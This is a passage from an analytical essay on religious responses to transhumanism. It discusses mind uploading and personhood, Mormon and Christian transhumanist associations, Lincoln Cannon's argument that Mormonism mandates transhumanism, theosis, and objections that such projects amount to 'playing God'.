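In his 2020 article, Mercer considers whether God could save such beings. His precedent is Paul's dispute with opponents who wanted Gentile converts to be circumcised. God's covenant with Abraham had required this change to the body, but Paul argued that accepting God's grace in faith was enough. Mercer thinks that if Christians could welcome a new category of believer in Paul's time, they may be able to welcome uploads, cyborgs and intelligent machines. God would still be the creator of these beings, working through the humans who built them. Mercer also cites Pope Francis's remark that he would baptise Martians if they asked. He leaves open whether the new beings would have free will, whether they would be fallen, and what kind of incarnation would address their fallenness.

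Mercer concedes that Gentiles were unquestionably human, and Paul told them that they could leave their bodies unaltered, not that they could do without bodies. Even if the precedent holds, it helps the copy more than it helps Ruth, because Mercer says an upload would be a new "creature" in at least some sense. A church could baptise both copies on those terms and still hold a funeral for Ruth.

Faruque would doubt that there was anybody to baptise. In the Islamic philosophy he draws on, consciousness is a kind of presence, in that a person is aware of herself before she forms any thought or picture of herself. A file can represent Ruth in any amount of detail, but a representation is not that awareness, even if the file is put into a robot. The self (*nafs*) in this tradition stands between body and spirit, so Faruque does not rely on a sharp division between mind and matter.

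His argument, however, depends on the premise that no computer process could reproduce consciousness, which Kurzweil would deny. Kurzweil also admits that there is no objective test for consciousness, which makes it hard for either of them to show whether a copy has it.

In *Disposable Bodies, Disabled Minds, and Christian Hope*, Sloane argues that people with severe intellectual disabilities would have no place in these virtual futures, and that Christian resurrection offers them a more cogent hope. His objection is close to Trothen's reason for refusing to define a person by her rational powers. Suppose Ruth had advanced dementia before the scan. An accurate copy would have dementia too, and technicians who tried to restore her lost memories would have to guess at many of them. Trothen does not discuss such a case, but her account of dementia implies that the woman who could still join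 in a hymn was fully Ruth. Someone who thinks Ruth is the pattern in her brain would have to say that much of her was gone before the scan.

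## Mormon and Christian transhumanists: technology as part of salvation

Mercer and Trothen describe two associations of believers who have made technology part of their faith, as evidence that religions are flexible enough to take up transhumanist aims. The Mormon Transhumanist Association began in 2006. The Christian Transhumanist Association came later and draws on a wider range of churches. Mercer and Trothen knew of no similar group in another major religion, though they quote Roy Jackson, who ends his book on Islam and transhumanism by calling for a Muslim one.

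The two groups show that a believer can be a transhumanist, but they don't show that many believers want to be one. *What Is Mormon Transhumanism?* (Cannon, 2015) put the Mormon association's membership in the hundreds, when the largest Mormon church had over 15 million members. Lincoln Cannon, a philosopher and technologist, helped found the association and was its president for ten years.

### Becoming gods

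In the fourth century Athanasius of Alexandria wrote of Jesus, "He was made man that we might be made god." This idea is called theosis, the raising of a person into God's life. Mercer and Trothen explain that Orthodox theologians try not to claim that anyone becomes fully divine, because that would be heresy in a religion with one God.

Mormons go further. Joseph Smith, who founded their religion in 1830, taught that God was once as humans are now, and that people must learn to become gods as earlier gods did. On this view, the difference between God and a human being is more like that between an adult and a child than that between a potter and a pot. Cannon (2024), in *Most Theologians Misunderstand Theosis*, rejects the permanent distinction between creature and Creator that other Christians insist on.

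Mormons also believe that God has a body, that spirit is a kind of matter, and that God organised the world out of matter that already existed. A God who works with existing materials under existing laws is a little like an engineer, so technology fits into Mormonism more easily than into most other religions.

### Cannon's argument from four premises

Cannon (2017), in *Mormonism Mandates Transhumanism*, argues that Mormons don't merely have permission to be transhumanists but a duty. His chapter appeared in the 2017 collection that Trothen and Mercer edited, which does not mean that either of them agrees with it. He starts from four premises:

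1. God commands people to use the means he has prescribed to take part in his work.
2. Science and technology are among those means.
3. God's work is for people to help each other attain godhood.
4. A glorified, immortal body is an essential attribute of godhood.

From the first two premises, Cannon deduces that God commands people to use science and technology in God's work. Adding the third, he concludes that God commands them to use science and technology to help each other become gods, and adding the fourth, to help each other gain glorified immortal bodies. Cannon considers this a fair description of transhumanism, though he admits that his conclusion is controversial among Mormons.

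Most other Christians would reject the third premise as Cannon means it. A Mormon would find that harder, because Cannon can quote scripture or a church president in support of each premise. For a Mormon, the argument depends mainly on the second premise. Cannon's evidence for it includes Nephi, who in the Book of Mormon builds a ship and uses a compass at God's command, and Smith's remark that new inventions would help to build up Zion faster. But Nephi's ship only took a family across an ocean, so it doesn't show that God intends technology to make people immortal.

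Cannon's last deduction has a gap, although he says that his conclusion must be true if the premises are. Suppose a coach orders her players to use the gym to help each other become champions, and every champion has a medal. She has not ordered them to make medals in the gym. In the same way, God could command people to use technology to heal and teach each other on the way to godhood, but could raise their bodies by some other means. The deduction would need a stronger second premise, that technology is a means to every part of God's work, including immortality. A believer could accept all four premises as Cannon words them and still reject this stronger one.

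Cannon has some further evidence. Brigham Young, who led the Mormons to Utah, taught that resurrected people would be ordained to resurrect others. The church also uses computers in its work on ordinances for the dead, such as baptisms in which a living person stands in for someone who has died. Mormons therefore have better grounds than most Christians for expecting human beings to take part in resurrection. But Young was talking about people who had already risen and held religious authority, not about scientists, and the computers help with the records of baptisms but do not perform them.

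Cannon also thinks that Mormons already believe in something like mind uploading. In Mormon belief, a mind lives in a spirit body before birth, moves into a mortal body, returns to a spirit body at death and finally receives an immortal body. He concludes that minds must be able to move from one material to another. He adds that information always needs some physical carrier, so an uploaded mind would still have a body of sorts.

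However, in Mormon belief a spirit is made of matter, so it moves from one body to another like a hand changing gloves. Uploading copies a pattern and may leave the original in place. Cannon says the Mormon story can accommodate the risk of duplication, and quotes Young on how precious it is to preserve one's identity. The quotations show that Young would have cared which of Ruth's two copies was Ruth, but they don't offer a way to decide.

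### Where the Latter-day Saint church stands

Dzugan's question in Reading Religion about how the Mormon church regards the Mormon Transhumanist Association seems to have no official answer. The association's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe it as an independent charity that does not speak for the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. They also state that the church has no official position on transhumanism or the association's work, though this is the association's account and not a statement by the church.

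The church has said more about related subjects. According to Cannon, it has no position on cryonics but encourages reasonable means of extending life, leaves families to judge what is reasonable after medical advice and prayer, and does not normally encourage cremation. He thinks these policies implicitly allow for cryonics. That reads a good deal into them, since a family can refuse cremation without wanting the body frozen. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *The Church on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a church leader, Elder Gong, who advised people not to be fearful of AI but to "embrace the possibilities in a careful way", though he was not recommending that they use it to live forever.

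Individual members disagree about transhumanism. Cannon (2024), in *Mormon Transhumanism and the Church*, writes that most react with cautious interest, and he answers twelve objections he has heard from the others. Some say that people need only God for salvation, or that transhumanists want salvation without Christ's Atonement or priesthood authority. He replies that people accept God's grace and also contribute their own effort. Meridian Magazine, which presents itself as a publication for church members, ran an article against transhumanism that Cannon (2025), in *Distorting Transhumanism at Meridian Magazine*, called fear-mongering.

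Dzugan also found that the textbook omits the association's public work, which includes monthly meetings, an annual conference and podcasts. The association also runs Project Lazarus, in which volunteers try to preserve the memory of loved ones through genealogy, genomics and cryonics.

### A more modest affirmation

Members of the Christian Transhumanist Association commit themselves to much less. In *The Christian Transhumanist Affirmation*, they say that Christ calls them to help renew creation by "working against illness, hunger, oppression, injustice, and death". They seek growth in every part of life, regard science and technology as an outgrowth of bearing God's image, and take the commands to love God and neighbour as their guide. They do not mention uploading, posthumans or becoming gods.

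Mercer and Trothen call the affirmation modest enough for both ardent and cautious advocates. They have their own ties to the association, so they are not outside observers.

The wording has become more modest since they quoted it. In the Christian Transhumanist Association's *Christian Transhumanist Affirmation (2016)*, members believed that technology, coupled with following Christ, "will empower us to become more human". Members now believe that it "can" empower them to grow into their identity as humans made in God's image. The new wording also avoids the question of who is less human, which would be awkward for Trothen, who refuses to rank people by their abilities.

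The Christian Transhumanist Association's *Who We Are* defines transhumanism as the view that people should use science and technology to improve the world, including humanity. Hardly anyone disagrees with that. A Christian who runs a food bank and believes in vaccines could agree with nearly all of this without feeling like a transhumanist. The definition makes Christian transhumanism easy to defend, but it leaves out the radical proposals that people argue about.

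### "Playing God"

Critics often object that both groups overstep the place God gave to human beings. In *Transhumanism*, Winyard argues that transhumanists would overturn moral and physical boundaries God has set for his creatures.

Philip Hefner's idea of the created co-creator is an answer to this. In Mercer and Trothen's account of his reasoning, humans bear the image of God, and God is creative, so God means humans to create. They must do so with humility, because they make mistakes and sin. They must also intend to do good and keep trying, as a community, to discern what God wants. On this view, someone who develops a new therapy is doing work God gave her rather than trespassing on God's territory.

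In a passage of the chapter marked as her own, Trothen says Hefner's proposal helps to "complicate" the warning against playing God. She thinks God's image in people suggests a mandate to create for the good, and calls this "a risky venture requiring humility and some audacity". She also draws on the ethicist Grace D. Cumming Long, who argues that people need creativity to remake the world to be just and compassionate. Trothen's own example is environmental damage, which people can assess and perhaps correct if they have the political will.

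Trothen claims only that refusing to create can also be a failure, not that nobody can play God. Her example is repair, which is easier to justify than making a new kind of being. Hefner's conditions are also hard to apply, because the people running a reckless project will usually believe that they are humble and mean well. An outsider can at least check whether they consulted anyone, and consultation is close to the co-design that Trothen and Mercer propose.

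Cannon, by contrast, more or less accepts the charge in his 2015 article, and compares humans to children who play at being adults because they will one day be adults. Hefner's created co-creators work with God but always remain creatures, so Trothen can use his idea without adopting the Mormon belief that people may become gods.

The stories in Genesis are a reason to limit confidence in these co-creators. Mercer and Trothen point out that God puts humans in charge of the garden, and in the next chapter the humans start making irresponsible decisions. Their descendants commit murder and build the tower of Babel. Mercer and Trothen also describe how the world wars damaged liberal optimism, and how theologians such as Karl Barth and Reinhold Niebuhr responded by stressing that people depend on God's grace.

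Cannon reads Babel as a warning against selfish and ungrateful engineers, not against engineering. He contrasts the tower with Noah's ark, another large project, which God approved because Noah was just. But Noah built the ark at God's request, and the builders of a brain scanner have received no such request. The reason God gives at Babel is also about power: "nothing will be restrained from them, which they have imagined to do." Cannon quotes this line, concedes that the Bible does not explain the moral any further, and takes his interpretation from later Mormon leaders.

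### The same treatment for different reasons

Mercer and Trothen think religious transhumanism differs from the secular kind. They write that most transhumanists see the body as a machine that needs repair and improvement, while most religions reject this account of a person as too simple. A religious transhumanist therefore has to fit the secular programme into a larger vision.

The Mormon association describes Mormon metaphysics as "rigorously materialist". But Mormons count spirit as matter, so they can be materialists without thinking that a person is only a machine.

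The difference is hard to find in the treatment itself. A surgeon who replaces a heart valve treats the heart as a pump, and even her most devout patients want her to. The difference may show in how doctors deal with the rest of the person. In *The Pilgrim's Progress or Regress?* (2024), a physician at Belmont University describes the death of a sister, Lillian, who had leukaemia. After a transplant, tests found no cancer, but she went into respiratory failure after a liver biopsy. When the family asked to speak to the doctor who had done the biopsy, a nurse told them he would not, because he dealt only with the liver, not the lungs.

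Mercer and Trothen take a second distinction from the theologian Ron Cole-Turner. He traces "transhumanism" to Dante, who coined *trasumanar* ("to pass beyond the human") to describe what happens to people as they rise into God's presence. For Cole-Turner, the way to life is "not found in preservation and extension but, paradoxically, in 'self-denial'", and in being willing to lose one's life. According to *The Pilgrim's Progress or Regress?*, he still welcomes technology as a way for people to take part in transforming creation, as long as they credit the work to God.

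The physician thinks this compromise fails. Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century theologian, understood progress as endless growth in virtue towards an infinite God. Francis Bacon understood it as growing power over nature, and the physician places all transhumanists, including Christian ones, on Bacon's side. But the two kinds of progress are compatible, because a doctor can become more loving by using Bacon's kind of science.

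Suppose two women take the same drug and each gains 300 healthy years. One wants not to die, and the other wants to keep caring for her disabled brother. The drug works equally well for both, so Cole-Turner's distinction lies entirely in their motives, which could change several times in 300 years. The difference would show only if there were too few doses and somebody had to give hers up, and a secular woman might be more willing to do that than a Christian. The distinction therefore holds, but it separates generous people from selfish ones more reliably than it separates religious transhumanists from secular ones.

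A clearer difference is whom the technology is for. Mormon scripture promises resurrection to everyone who has ever lived, and Cannon recognises that cryonics could never achieve this, because almost none of the dead are frozen. He suggests that detailed family history research might one day let people simulate their ancestors and turn the simulations into resurrections. A simulation of a great-grandmother based on parish registers would be mostly guesswork, but someone who only wanted to preserve himself would have no reason to attempt it.

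Despite their theology, both groups became affiliates of Humanity+, which Mercer and Trothen call the leading secular transhumanist organisation. The Mormon Transhumanist Association now lists an article by Cannon, *The Death of Transhumanism*, on how Humanity+ dissolved after its membership declined, so the two religious groups have outlasted it.

Scholars also disagree about how far secular transhumanism resembles a religion. Horváth and Lovász (2026), in *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, report that Hava Tirosh-Samuelson calls transhumanism a "secular faith", while Boris Rähme calls it an ideology because most of its supporters do not appeal to anything supernatural. Horváth and Lovász prefer to study what transhumanists experience. They cite a Mormon transhumanist who remembered lying in hospital after a difficult birth, listening to the machines that had saved her and her son, and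 feeling grateful to them. They see features of religious experience in this, although many nonreligious mothers must have felt much the same.

Uploading would challenge Cole-Turner's distinction more than a drug would. If a backup preserved a person, a firefighter who had made one that morning could run into a burning house and risk only that day's memories. She could no longer lose her life for anyone, even if she were just as brave as before.
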